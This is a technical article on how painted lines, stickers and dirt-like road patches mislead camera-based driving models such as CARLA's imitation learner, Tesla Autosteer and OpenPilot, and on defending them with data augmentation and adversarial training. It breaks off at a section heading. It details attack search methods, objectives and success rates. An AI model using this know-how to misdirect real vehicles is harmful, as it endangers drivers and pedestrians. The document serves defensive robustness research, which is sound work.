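# Defending end-to-end driving models against adversarial road markings with data augmentation and adversarial training

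## End-to-end driving models and the threat from road markings

An end-to-end driving model is a machine-learning model, trained as a whole, that turns a car's sensor data into driving commands or a planned path. The older approach uses separate programs to find lanes and objects, predict how other road users will move, plan a path and control the steering. Engineers tune each program to its own target, and errors can go unnoticed where one program passes its output to the next. End-to-end training optimises everything between camera and output for the final driving behaviour. The term has become looser over time. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), counts a system as end-to-end even if it builds a map of the scene along the way, provided that it learns the map to support planning.

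End-to-end driving models depend heavily on cameras, so changing how the road looks can change how the car drives. An adversarial marking is paint, tape or a patch that someone puts on the road surface to make a driving model act wrongly. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) used one or two black lines to make a simulated car leave its lane or crash. A human driver would probably take the lines for skid marks.

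### What goes in and what comes out

The model in that experiment is small, and its design is public. It comes with CARLA, a driving simulator widely used in research, and follows the method of *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017). In imitation learning, a network learns to reproduce an expert driver's action for a given camera image. Plain imitation learning fails at junctions because the same image is compatible with turning left, turning right and driving straight on. Codevilla and colleagues removed this ambiguity by also giving the network a command.

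At every time step the network receives a single forward-facing image of 200 by 88 pixels, the car's current speed and a command. CARLA issues four commands: left, right or straight at an intersection, and "follow the lane" everywhere else. Eight convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns) and two further layers condense the image into a list of numbers. A small separate network does the same for the speed. The command selects which of several output branches receives the combined numbers. That branch outputs a steering angle and an acceleration, which is negative for braking. The version in CARLA outputs steering, throttle and brake.

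No stage of this network identifies lanes or kerbs in a form that an engineer could check. A dark stripe on the asphalt passes through the same layers as a real lane line, and its effect on the steering depends on the patterns those layers learned from the training data.

Current planners have more components. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presented the best-known, UniAD, which converts images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a grid of learned features laid out as though seen from above. One module detects and tracks other road users on this grid, and another maps lanes, dividers, crossings and the drivable area. Two more forecast how the road users will move and which grid cells they will occupy. The planner combines this information with a command (turn left, turn right or keep forward) and outputs waypoints, the positions the car should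 pass through next. When the trained model is running, a final optimisation step moves the waypoints away from cells forecast to be occupied.

That last step guards against collisions, but it would do little against paint, which occupies no space. If the mapping module reported a false lane divider, the occupancy check would have no basis for correcting it.

VAD, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), is a planner of the same family and also outputs a trajectory. Dense grids take a lot of computation and blur individual objects together, so VAD represents lanes and road users as vectors, which compactly describe separate lines and paths.

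The newest branch of end-to-end driving models builds on vision-language models, which process images and text together. Guan and colleagues list EMMA (2025), which takes camera images, a route and text prompts and outputs its plan as text, and SimLingo (2025), which turns images and language into an action or trajectory. They warn that such a model's explanation may not match its action. With road markings, this could mean that a model correctly describes a painted line as a stray mark but still steers around it.

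### What an attacker can do

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. A digital attack alters the image data after the camera has taken the picture. A physical attack, such as an adversarial road marking, changes the scene itself. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a further kind that exploits the hardware, for instance by using sound to disturb the sensors of a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture.

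Much of the theory of defence grew up around digital attacks under a pixel budget, a limit on how far the altered image may depart from the original. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one, the budget requires

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the size of the budget and $p$ fixes how to measure the change. With $p = \infty$ the limit applies to each pixel separately. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets an attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 steps, which a person would hardly notice. With $p = 2$ the limit applies to the square root of the summed squares of all the shifts, so an attacker can spend more on some pixels by spending less on others.

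Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel slightly to raise the model's error. A black-box attacker cannot compute the model's gradients, but the term covers quite different levels of access. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a study of adversarial training for planners such as UniAD, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) allow their black-box attacker to know the architecture and prepare the attack on a model of the same design. Sahu and colleagues forbid even queries, so their attacker must use a substitute model or ready-made distortions. The painted-line attack of Boloor and colleagues needs no gradients but does need many trial drives with the target model. A claim of black-box robustness therefore means little without a description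 of the attacker's access.

An attacker who paints a road faces different limits. The pattern generator built by Boloor and colleagues gives a fair list of what the attacker can choose: the number of lines, and each line's position, angle, length, width, colour and opacity. The attacker makes these choices once, before the car arrives. Let $a$ be the bare road at the chosen spot and $\delta$ the pattern, so that $a + \delta$ is the painted road. The camera records $a + \delta$ in successive frames from the moment the spot comes into view until the car has driven over it, and the model produces a new steering output for each frame. The pattern's size and shape in the image change as the car moves, although the paint itself stays the same.

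An attacker who paints the road cannot control the car's speed or exact position in the lane, the light, the weather, the processing inside the camera, the navigation command, or any part of the image outside the marked stretch of road. The pattern has to work across a whole series of views, but each view is another chance to push the steering in the same direction.

These limits are very different from a pixel budget, which lets an attacker alter the whole image, but only faintly. A black line on grey asphalt may darken a pixel by 100 steps, far beyond a budget of 8, but it cannot change how the sky or the car in front appears. Each kind of attack can make changes that the other cannot, so a defence that works against one may fail against the other.

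The measured effect of a marking also depends on the type of test. An open-loop test runs the model on recorded images and compares its outputs with what a human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the outputs drive the car, usually a simulated one, and so determine what the camera records next. Open-loop tests need few resources and are easy to repeat, but as Guan and colleagues point out, they cannot measure how well the model recovers from its own mistakes. According to the review *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), the original evidence for UniAD came from open-loop tests. Such tests can overstate or understate the danger of a marking. A car may correct one large steering error within a few frames and stay in its lane, whereas a slight but steady bias that barely affects the open-loop score may carry it across the centre line.

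### Three training objectives

Training a driving model means adjusting its parameters to make a measure of error as small as possible. Ordinary training, data augmentation and adversarial training differ in which error they minimise.

Suppose that the training data consist of $N$ recorded moments. For moment $i$, $x_i$ is the input and $y_i$ the correct output, for example what the expert driver did. The model $f_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$ (theta), and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is its output. The loss $L$ measures how far that output is from $y_i$. For their imitation learner Codevilla and colleagues used the squared error in steering plus a weighted squared error in acceleration. For a planner with several modules, Zhang and colleagues add up the losses of all of them. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data as recorded:

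$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Data augmentation trains on altered copies. Let $A(x_i, \delta)$ be the input after an alteration $\delta$, and let $P$ be the probability distribution from which the alterations come. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim P}$ stands for the average over alterations drawn from $P$:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim P}\Big[ L\big(f_\theta(A(x_i, \delta)),\, y_i\big) \Big]$$

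The training program approximates this average over many rounds by drawing a new random alteration each time an image comes up.

Adversarial training replaces the average over alterations with the worst case. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They start from a threat set $S$, the set of changes that an attacker is assumed able to make, and minimise the loss under the most damaging member of that set:

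$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(A(x_i, \delta)),\, y_i\big)$$

Under a pixel budget, $A(x_i, \delta)$ is $x_i + \delta$, and $S$ contains every $\delta$ within the budget. For road markings, $S$ would contain the patterns and positions that a painter could manage, and $A$ would have to render the paint as the camera would record it. Training alternates between searching $S$ for the alteration that most increases the current model's loss and adjusting $\theta$ to lower the loss on that altered input. The search starts over after each adjustment because changing $\theta$ also changes which alterations the model is vulnerable to.

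The average loss can be far below the worst-case loss. Suppose, as an invented example, that a line can go in 1,000 positions on a stretch of road. In 995 of them the loss is 0.1, and in the other five it is 10 and the car crashes. If $P$ makes every position equally likely, the average loss is about 0.15, which looks harmless, but the worst-case loss is 10. Augmentation samples a dangerous position only once in 200 draws on average. An attacker who can try out placements will look for those five positions, and so will a good inner search.

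Adversarial training also provides a form of guarantee. Mądry and colleagues note that if the worst-case loss on an input is small enough, no alteration in $S$ can fool the model on that input. In practice the guarantee is weaker, because the inner search is a hard optimisation problem when the model is a neural network, and it may not find the worst alteration. The guarantee also doesn't cover alterations outside $S$.

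The choice of $P$ or $S$ therefore determines what the defence covers. Codevilla and colleagues trained their imitation learner with extensive augmentation, which they found crucial for generalisation. Their $P$ contained random changes in contrast, brightness and tone, blur, several kinds of noise, and masked rectangles of roughly one per cent of the image each, but no lines lying on the road in correct perspective. Extensive augmentation therefore did not expose the model to anything like an adversarial marking.

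Both defences assume that $y_i$ stays the same after the alteration. This is right for a meaningless black line, which should not affect the driving, but wrong for a new lane line from the highway authority, which should. Whoever defines $P$ or $S$ for road markings has to separate the marks that a car should ignore from those that it should obey, and the two can look much alike.

### The 2019 sticker test on a Tesla

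A test on a production car ran into this difficulty. In March 2019 Tencent Keen Security Lab, the security research group of the Chinese company Tencent, published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* on its test of a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The car's Autosteer function was a lane-keeping system in a driver-assistance package that required human supervision. A neural network detected lanes and a separate controller used them to steer, so Autosteer was not an end-to-end driving model in the sense used here.

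The researchers first tried to hide a real lane line from the car. Patches around the line removed it from the car's display, but even the smallest set that worked was so conspicuous that they expected a driver to notice. They concluded that the lane detector was robust against this attack. They then tried to create a fake line by sticking a few small markers on the ground at an intersection. The car, in Autosteer, followed the markers as though they continued the line on its right. Halfway across the intersection, it mistook the left-hand line of the road ahead for its right-hand line and drove into the oncoming lane.

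The report describes one such scene and gives no success rate, and the software is now more than eight years old. The test is therefore evidence that inconspicuous marks on a real road could misdirect a real car of that period, but it does not measure how current models would fare. The researchers' untested explanation is of more lasting interest. They suspected that Tesla's training data included many broken and partly hidden lane lines, which would explain why a real line was so hard to erase. If they were right, the training examples covered missing paint but not false paint, and a detector that had learned to complete a lane from a few fragments did the same with a few stickers.

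## How painted lines and road patches mislead a driving model

Tencent's researchers chose where to put their stickers by hand, while Boloor and colleagues used a search program. The program painted a pattern on a simulated road, ran the driving model over it, scored the result, and tried another pattern.

### Searching for a damaging line

The researchers modified CARLA to overlay a square canvas of 200 by 200 pixels, as wide as the road, on the asphalt at a chosen spot. The program draws black lines on the canvas and leaves the rest transparent. A single line of fixed length and width has two parameters, position and angle. A pair of parallel lines has three, because the gap between them can also vary. Two lines that need not be parallel have four, a position and an angle each. In the general case, with any number of lines, each line has six parameters.

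Each extra parameter makes an exhaustive search much longer. At a spacing of 20 pixels, searching over a single line takes about 375 simulated drives, a parallel pair 1,440, and two independent lines 12,960. A drive lasts 20 to 40 seconds, so the search over two independent lines would take three to six days for one stretch of road. Boloor and colleagues estimate around 45 days, which may be a typo for 4.5. CARLA provides no gradient from the crash back to the paint, so the only way to score a pattern was to simulate a drive over it. Later work avoided this obstacle with differentiable image compositing.

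The search also needs a suitable score. A crash either happens or doesn't, so a pattern that almost causes one would score no better than a pattern with no effect. Boloor and colleagues therefore compared three objectives that change gradually. Let $s_t$ be the steering output in frame $t$ with the pattern on the road, positive to the right, and $q_t$ the car's position. Let $s_t^0$ and $q_t^0$ be the same quantities from a drive on the bare road. The objectives are

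$$\text{steering sum: } \sum_t s_t \qquad \text{absolute steering difference: } \sum_t |s_t - s_t^0|$$

$$\text{path deviation: } \sqrt{\sum_t \|q_t - q_t^0\|^2}$$

An attacker maximises the steering sum to push the car right and minimises it to push the car left. The attacker cannot choose the direction with the other two objectives, because they measure only how far the drive departs from normal.

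To save drives, the researchers used Bayesian optimisation, a method for functions that are expensive to evaluate. It fits a statistical model, here a Gaussian process, to all the scores collected so far. For any untried pattern $\delta$ the fitted model gives a predicted score $\mu(\delta)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(\delta)$. The program then tries the pattern with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, $y_{\max}$:

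$$u(\delta) = \big(\mu(\delta) - y_{\max}\big)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(\delta)\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(\delta) - y_{\max}}{\sigma(\delta)}$$

Here $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. The formula favours patterns similar to those that have already worked, but it also raises the score of patterns about which little is known. Each search began with 400 random drives to tune the statistical model, then ran 600 guided ones. It found successful patterns at about the same rate as random search in the random phase and much faster afterwards.

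### Results on bends and straight roads

Boloor and colleagues chose stretches of road that the model drove with minimal infractions when there was no paint. The table shows the outcomes of the 600 guided drives for each scenario and objective as percentages. One drive can count in several columns, because a car that leaves the road on the far side has first crossed the opposite lane.

| Scenario | Objective | Safe | Opposite lane | Off road | Collision |
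|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | Steering sum | 72.2 | 24.5 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| Right turn | Path deviation | 57.2 | 40.2 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| Right turn | Absolute steering difference | 0 | 100 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| Straight road | Steering sum | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight road | Path deviation | 23.8 | 76.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Straight road | Absolute steering difference | 22.7 | 77.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| Left turn | Steering sum | 18.2 | 81.8 | 0 | 0 |
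| Left turn | Path deviation | 64.6 | 35.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Left turn | Absolute steering difference | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |

With the absolute steering difference as its objective, the search for harmful line patterns caused a collision in 95.2% of right-turn drives and sent the car into the opposite lane in 77.3% of drives on the straight road. These rates measure how often the search found a harmful pattern once it had some information about where to look, not the odds that two random lines will crash the car. Right turns were by far the most dangerous. In an earlier sweep of parallel lines on a right turn, the damaging patterns fell within a narrow range of angles, 90 to 115 degrees, and smaller gaps worked slightly better than wide ones.

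### Why the steering sum made the model look robust

On the same straight road, with the same model and number of guided drives, 99% of drives were safe when the search used the steering sum, but only 22.7% were safe when it used the absolute steering difference.

The difference arises because the model was trained from randomly shifted starting positions and so learned to steer back after a disturbance. Suppose the paint makes the model steer left by 0.3 for ten frames, and the model then steers right by 0.3 for ten more. The car points straight ahead again, but it may now be in the wrong lane. The steering sum is zero, as on a bare straight road, so it doesn't guide the search toward similar patterns. The absolute steering difference is 6, because the swerve and the correction both add to it.

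On the left turn, the successful attack the researchers examined had a steering sum close to that of a normal drive for another reason. The paint changed the throttle as well as the steering, so the car sped up and got further along its path. An objective based only on steering does not directly measure this change in speed. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) targeted both speed and steering and produced average speed errors of 11 to 22 km/h, but it altered the pixels of recorded video rather than marking the road.

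A weak search for attacks can make a driving model look more robust than it is, as work on the painted-line attack shows. *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, He and colleagues, 2019), the first version of the work, swept a coarse grid of single and parallel lines with the steering sum as the objective, and found driving straight "rather robust" to the attack. The later version used a better objective and let the lines lie at any angle to each other. Its attack forced the car out of its lane in most of the guided drives, though straight roads were still harder to attack than bends.

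The choice of search objective affects defences as well as attacks. If the inner search in adversarial training used the steering sum as its objective on straight roads, the model would train mostly on harmless lines. A later test with the same objective would find few failures, whether or not the training had helped.

### Choosing the car's route, and fooling a second model

Boloor and colleagues also tried to make the car take a route the attacker chose, which they called hijacking. At a three-way junction, they first changed the navigation command, for example from "right" to "left", and recorded the resulting steering. They then restored the original command and searched for lines that brought the steering as close as possible to the recording. They counted a hijack as successful only if the car took the attacker's route without a crash or other infraction.

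The attack's success rate was 25.9% for making the car drive straight on instead of turning right, and 23.7% for making it drive straight on instead of turning left. It was 14.8% for right instead of straight on, 14.3% for right instead of left, and 1.4% for left instead of right. No pattern made the car turn left when it should have driven straight on. These rates are far lower than the crash rates, as expected for a stricter goal. The navigation command may also have offered some protection, because it selects the output branch, and the paint had to make a branch trained on one manoeuvre produce the steering for another. Still, the attack succeeded at least once in five of the six cases, so paint can sometimes override a correct command.

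Some patterns from the grid sweep also worked against a second model supplied with CARLA, which was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for good driving) instead of by copying an expert. An attacker may therefore not need the exact model in the target car. The reinforcement learner failed more often than the imitation learner, but it also drove worse in unfamiliar conditions without any attack. Both models learned in the same simulated world, so their shared failures might reflect how roads look in CARLA more than a weakness common to all camera-based driving.

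### What the network responded to

To find out why the lines worked, Boloor and colleagues used a deconvolution network, which runs the layers of a trained network in reverse. They kept the 200 strongest activations (internal outputs) in the fifth of the eight convolutional layers, set the others to zero, and traced the strongest back to the pixels that produced them.

On a right-hand bend without added lines, the strongest activations came mainly from pixels along the double yellow line in the middle of the road, and the steering output was +0.58, to the right. With two black lines added to the same bend, the strongest activations came from those lines, and the output changed to −0.18, to the left. On a left-hand bend without added lines, the strongest activations came from the kerb, and the output was −0.24.

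The painted right-hand bend and the bare left-hand bend gave similar pictures. The researchers speculated that the network mistook the lines for a kerb and steered to avoid hitting it, and they treated the left-hand bend as confirmation. The comparison is too weak to confirm this, because it used one frame per case and the method shows where strong activations come from but not what they represent. A network that steered left at any long dark edge at that angle, kerb or not, could produce the same pictures.

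Either reading suggests a gap in the training data. If the model mostly saw such edges where the right response was to steer left, training would have done little to teach it that a flat black line on a right-hand bend should not affect steering. Boloor and colleagues concluded that designers should consider more diverse training samples. The obvious addition would be images of bends with stray lines, paired with the steering that would be correct without the lines. The data set would also need plenty of real kerbs, or the model might learn to ignore those too.

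### The Dirty Road Patch attack

The painted-line attack worked against research models in a simulator. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people install in their own cars. Its lane-centring function keeps the car in the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. In the version tested, released in December 2019, a neural network detected the lane lines and a separate controller steered along the path midway between them. Like Tesla's Autosteer, this version was therefore not strictly an end-to-end driving model.

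The attack uses an adhesive sheet, like those used to cover cracks in the road, printed with a pattern that looks like dirt. The pattern contains only shades of grey that are darker than the lane markings. Where the sheet covers a real lane line, the attacker redraws the line on top, so human drivers still see the correct lane lines.

Misleading the network in a single frame barely moves the car, because OpenPilot limits how quickly the steering can change. At 72 km/h, even an extreme error shifts the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame. A patch therefore has to mislead the network over many consecutive frames, while the car's drift changes the camera's view.

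Sato and colleagues handled this without a full simulator. They took a recorded drive along the target road, converted each frame into a view from above, inserted the patch and converted the result back into the camera's view. OpenPilot then computed its steering from the altered frame. A simple model of vehicle motion turned that steering into a new position for the car, and the program shifted and rotated the next recorded frame to match. The attack is white-box, but gradients cannot pass through some of the controller's steps, so the optimisation worked on the controller's planned path instead. It adjusted the patch's greys to bend this path to one side, over all frames together.

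The attack was tested on 40 short clips of real driving, half on highways and half on local roads, with one attempt to steer the car left and one to steer it right on each clip. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a commonly used average for driver reaction time. The success rate was between 97.5% and 100%, depending on how faint the dirt had to look, and successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average. The patches were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long.

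For comparison, the researchers drew a solid white line within the same area as the patch, using the most effective position they tried. At a length of 36 metres, the line succeeded in 53.75% of cases and the patch in 100%. At 12 metres, the line succeeded in 2.5% and the patch in 66.25%. A short extra line had almost no effect on OpenPilot where real lane markings were present.

The researchers never drove a car over a patch on a road, which they list among the limitations, so the evidence that the patch would work there comes from separate tests. In a 1:12 scale model of a road, with a printed patch and OpenPilot's own camera, the system's steering command was 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees predicted with the digital version. The effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting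 positions. The researchers also tested a real Toyota Camry by feeding a recorded attack directly into the driving software at the point where the lane detector's output would arrive. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten trials, and its automatic emergency braking never intervened.

Attentive drivers might not take over in time. When Sato and colleagues showed 100 people images of the approaching patch, fewer than a quarter said they would take over before the patch began to affect the car, even with the most visible pattern.

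The researchers also tried five defences that alter the camera image before it reaches the network and require no retraining: JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels, random noise, median blurring (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood) and an autoencoder (a network that rebuilds the image from a compressed version). At strong settings, all five reduced the attack's success but also made the car start leaving its lane when there was no attack. At settings that kept normal driving intact, the patch still succeeded in 99 to 100% of cases. Sato and colleagues suggest that such filters mainly disrupt changes too faint for people to see, whereas the dirt on the patch is visible. They left adversarial training of the lane detector for future work.

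### A white line against four lane detectors

OpenPilot's resistance to a white line was atypical. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, connected four published lane detectors to OpenPilot's controller and tested them on 20 recorded highway drives, with attacks to the left and right. SCNN decides whether each pixel belongs to a lane line. UltraFast picks one position for a line in each row of the image. PolyLaneNet fits a curve to each line, and LaneATT adjusts straight candidate lines.

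A search program chose the start, end and width of a white line without using the detector's gradients. The table compares this line with a Dirty Road Patch made with full knowledge of the detector. It gives the percentage of cases in which the car moved at least 0.735 metres in the intended direction, enough to touch the lane line from the centre of a highway lane. The last column gives the detector's accuracy, by the standard lane-detection measure, on still images that contain a white line.

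| Detector | Drifted without attack | Moved by white line | Moved by patch | Accuracy with white line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 20 | 90 | 78 | 78 |
| UltraFast | 25 | 83 | 75 | 58 |
| SCNN | 30 | 58 | 78 | 72 |
| PolyLaneNet | 5 | 30 | 48 | 68 |

The plain line worked better than the optimised patch against LaneATT and UltraFast. This may be partly because the detectors performed poorly on this footage. All four were trained on a different data set, and three of them let the car stray from the human driver's path in 20 to 30% of drives without any attack. Sato and Chen compared each attacked drive with the same drive without the attack, so these failures don't automatically count as successes for the line, but an unsteady detector is probably easier to mislead.

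LaneATT had the highest accuracy on still images with a white line and the worst result when its output steered the car. Under the standard measure, a detected point on a lane line counts as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true position. A detected lane that bends slightly may pass this test and still steer the car out of its lane. One that runs parallel to the real lane but a little too far to the side may fail, even though it would keep the car straight.

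PolyLaneNet is less robust than its good result suggests. When it was steering, lines designed for it moved the car out of position, in either direction, in 48% of cases, while lines designed for LaneATT did so in 90%. The search run directly on PolyLaneNet had evidently missed many damaging lines, much as the search with the steering sum had missed the dangerous patterns on the straight road. A defender who tests a model only with attacks designed for that model could therefore badly underestimate the danger.

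Lines made for other detectors could fool both SCNN and PolyLaneNet, and those made for LaneATT succeeded against SCNN in 73% of cases. This weakens a reassuring observation in *WIP*, a 2022 workshop paper and later version of the study. Sato and Chen noted there that the Tesla Model S labelled pixels as SCNN does and OpenPilot fitted curves as PolyLaneNet does, and they credited the manufacturers with carefully choosing the more resistant designs.

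### Attacks on newer systems

These experiments are four to seven years old. The imitation learner dates from 2017, and the lane detectors are older than planners such as UniAD and VAD. Studies from 2025 and 2026 test newer components and planners, mostly with patches or printed posters.

*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) applies the idea of a disguised road surface to current 3D object detectors, which estimate from camera images where other road users are. It describes posters with the texture of a road that make a detector report an object where there is none. The attack, which includes physical tests with printed posters, works best from 9 to 10 metres away. Closer up, the camera may not capture the whole poster, and further away the poster fills too little of the image. A false obstacle could make a car brake or swerve, but these tests measured only detection.

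The module that maps lanes and road edges as the car drives is a more direct target for false markings, because planners such as VAD rely on it. According to *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), no earlier research had examined physical attacks on such modules. Its survey of attacks on lane detection also shows that attackers don't have to leave anything on the road. Researchers have used shadows and lanes projected from drones or digital billboards, and a defence trained only on black paint would not have covered these.

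*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) said it was still unclear how robust driving models based on vision-language models are to physical attacks, and proposed a closed-loop comparison in CARLA.

*Off the Rails* (2026) gives the clearest numbers for recent end-to-end planners. It tests physical patches on DiffusionDrive and variants of the GTRS planner, using driving logs from the NAVSIM benchmark. With a patch designed to work across many scenes, DiffusionDrive's planned path left too little time before a collision in 22.8% of cases, up from 4.9%. In a detailed test on a single log, no planner left the road or drove the wrong way, and the danger came mainly from frontal collisions. By contrast, the painted lines of 2019 often made the car change lanes on straight roads but seldom made it crash. The patch results show that a recent planner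 is vulnerable to physical changes in the scene, but they don't show how it would respond to paint, because a patch need not lie on the road surface.

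## Adding marked roads to the training data

Developers can use data augmentation against adversarial markings by adding random lines to the roads in the training data while leaving the correct steering unchanged. The model should then learn to ignore such lines.

### Making the training examples

A program first picks random values for the pattern's parameters and draws the pattern on a transparent canvas, as the generator for the painted-line attack does. *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Boloor and colleagues, 2020) used a similar generator to paint rectangles, each with its own width, length, sideways offset, angle and colour. Both teams built their generators for attacks, but a defender could use them to produce training data.

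The program then has to put the pattern on the road. In a simulator, it can lay the canvas on the asphalt and have a car drive over it, and the simulator renders the perspective and lighting. In the experiments of Boloor and colleagues, a typical drive recorded at ten frames per second produced 60 to 100 images, all of the same pattern.

Compositing avoids the need for a new drive each time, because it inserts the pattern into frames that already exist. For each pixel $n$ of a recorded frame, Yang and colleagues work out which point of the canvas the pixel shows, $G(n)$. The mapping $G$ is a homography, the geometric relation between two views of the same flat surface. For a single figure, the colour of the pixel in the altered frame is

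$$I'(n) = \big(1 - V(G(n))\big)\, I(n) + V(G(n))\,\big(Cc + b\big)$$

where $I(n)$ is the recorded colour and $V$ is 1 inside the painted figure, 0 outside it and a fraction along its edge. The paint has the colour $c$, and the matrix $C$ and vector $b$ convert this into the colour the camera would record under the prevailing light.

To find $G$, $C$ and $b$, Yang and colleagues ran the simulator 61 times for every stretch of road, mostly with coloured calibration points or a canvas of a single colour. They could then composite any number of patterns without another run. With real footage, a developer could obtain $G$ by calibrating the camera and measuring the car's motion accurately. However, the formula assumes a flat surface, which real roads don't always have, and the pattern would cover any car standing on the marked spot unless the program masked that car out. Yang and colleagues avoided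 the second problem by designing their patterns on empty roads.

Within one drive, $V$ and $c$ stay the same and only $G$ changes from frame to frame. The line therefore behaves like paint, appearing as a short streak in the distance, then growing and moving down the image as the car approaches. A line pasted onto the same pixels in every frame would look more like a scratch on the lens. Drawing a new line for each frame would make the marks jump about. This would matter little to CARLA's imitation learner, which takes one image at a time. But a planner that combines several frames could learn to ignore the marks because they jump, and then fail on real paint, which moves steadily with the road surface.

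The last step is to pair each image with the action a competent driver would take. A meaningless line of flat paint does not affect the car's motion, so the right action at a given position and speed is the same as on the bare road, and a composited frame can keep the steering and acceleration recorded with the original. In a simulator, an automated driver that follows the map instead of the camera can supply the label. If the planner has a mapping module, the map label also stays the same, so training directly penalises the planner for predicting a false lane divider. Genuine markings are the exception, because a driver should respond to them.

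Many other alterations do change the correct action. Turning the image sideways, for instance, makes the car appear to head in a different direction. Codevilla and colleagues left out all image rotations and shifts for this reason.

### How many patterns random sampling can cover

The sweep of parallel lines on a right turn gives a first idea of how often random sampling would produce a dangerous pattern. The successful attacks lay at angles between 90 and 115 degrees. If the program draws angles uniformly from 0 to 180 degrees, the share in that range is

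$$\frac{115 - 90}{180} \approx 0.139$$

or about 14%. Out of 1,000 random patterns, roughly 139 would lie at a dangerous angle, which seems plenty. But the angle is only one parameter, and a pattern at a dangerous angle can still be harmless in the wrong place. Suppose, for illustration, that only a tenth of the positions and a fifth of the gaps between the lines were dangerous. The share of dangerous patterns would then fall to about 0.28%, or three in 1,000.

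Each additional parameter makes the space harder to cover. The table divides the range of every parameter into ten bins, and each combination of bins is one cell. The last column shows how long it would take to drive over one pattern from each cell, at 30 seconds per drive.

| Pattern | Parameters | Cells | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line of fixed length and width | 2 | 100 | 50 minutes |
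| Two parallel lines | 3 | 1,000 | 8 hours |
| Two independent lines of fixed length and width | 4 | 10,000 | 3.5 days |
| Two lines, with length, width, colour and opacity also free | 12 | 10¹² | 950,000 years |

Compositing is faster but still too slow to cover every cell. A program that produced 1,000 images per second would need about 32 years to make one image for each of the 10¹² cells. Five coloured rectangles, the largest pattern that Yang and colleagues tested, have 35 parameters and therefore 10³⁵ cells. All of these figures are for one stretch of road.

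A neural network may not need an example from every cell, because it can interpolate. If it has learned to ignore a line at 95 degrees, it will probably also ignore one at 97. The number of cells also overstates how much the patterns differ. Swapping the two lines gives the same pattern, a nearly transparent line looks much the same in any colour, and small differences don't show up in an image of 200 by 88 pixels. Ideally, the network would learn a general rule, such as that a dark strip with no height is not a kerb, and apply it to patterns unlike any in the training data.

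The attacks give this reply some support. Bayesian optimisation relies on similar patterns having similar effects, and it found damaging lines much faster than random search. The damaging patterns must therefore be clustered to some extent, at least for two lines with four parameters. A random sample that included some of them could help the network learn to handle similar ones.

The evidence is less encouraging for more complicated patterns. Yang and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with their own gradient-based method on 40 stretches of road in CARLA. They scored each drive in penalty points: 2 for a lane violation, 6 for hitting another vehicle or a fixed object, and 9 for hitting a pedestrian. When the number of coloured rectangles increased from one to five, the average penalty rose only from 4.30 to 4.73 with Bayesian optimisation, but from 5.20 to 6.65 with the gradient method.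 The gap was widest on straight roads with four rectangles, where Bayesian optimisation averaged 0.97 points and the gradient method 5.16.

Very damaging patterns of four rectangles evidently existed on those straight roads, but searches of 1,000 drives, the first 400 of them random, mostly missed them. Random augmentation would probably miss them too. The network might still handle them by generalising from other patterns, but it would have to do so across much larger gaps than the two degrees in the example above. Finding out whether it does requires attacking the retrained model.

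A developer could improve the odds by sampling more often from angles where attacks are known to succeed, such as 90 to 115 degrees on right turns. This range comes from attacks on the original model, however, and the retrained model may have different weak spots. The training images also need to cover varied weather and lighting, or the model will have to generalise to new lighting as well as new shapes. Patterns that Yang and colleagues designed for a clear noon also caused infractions in cloudy weather, in rain and at sunset, although with lower penalties.

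### Learning to recover from a swerve

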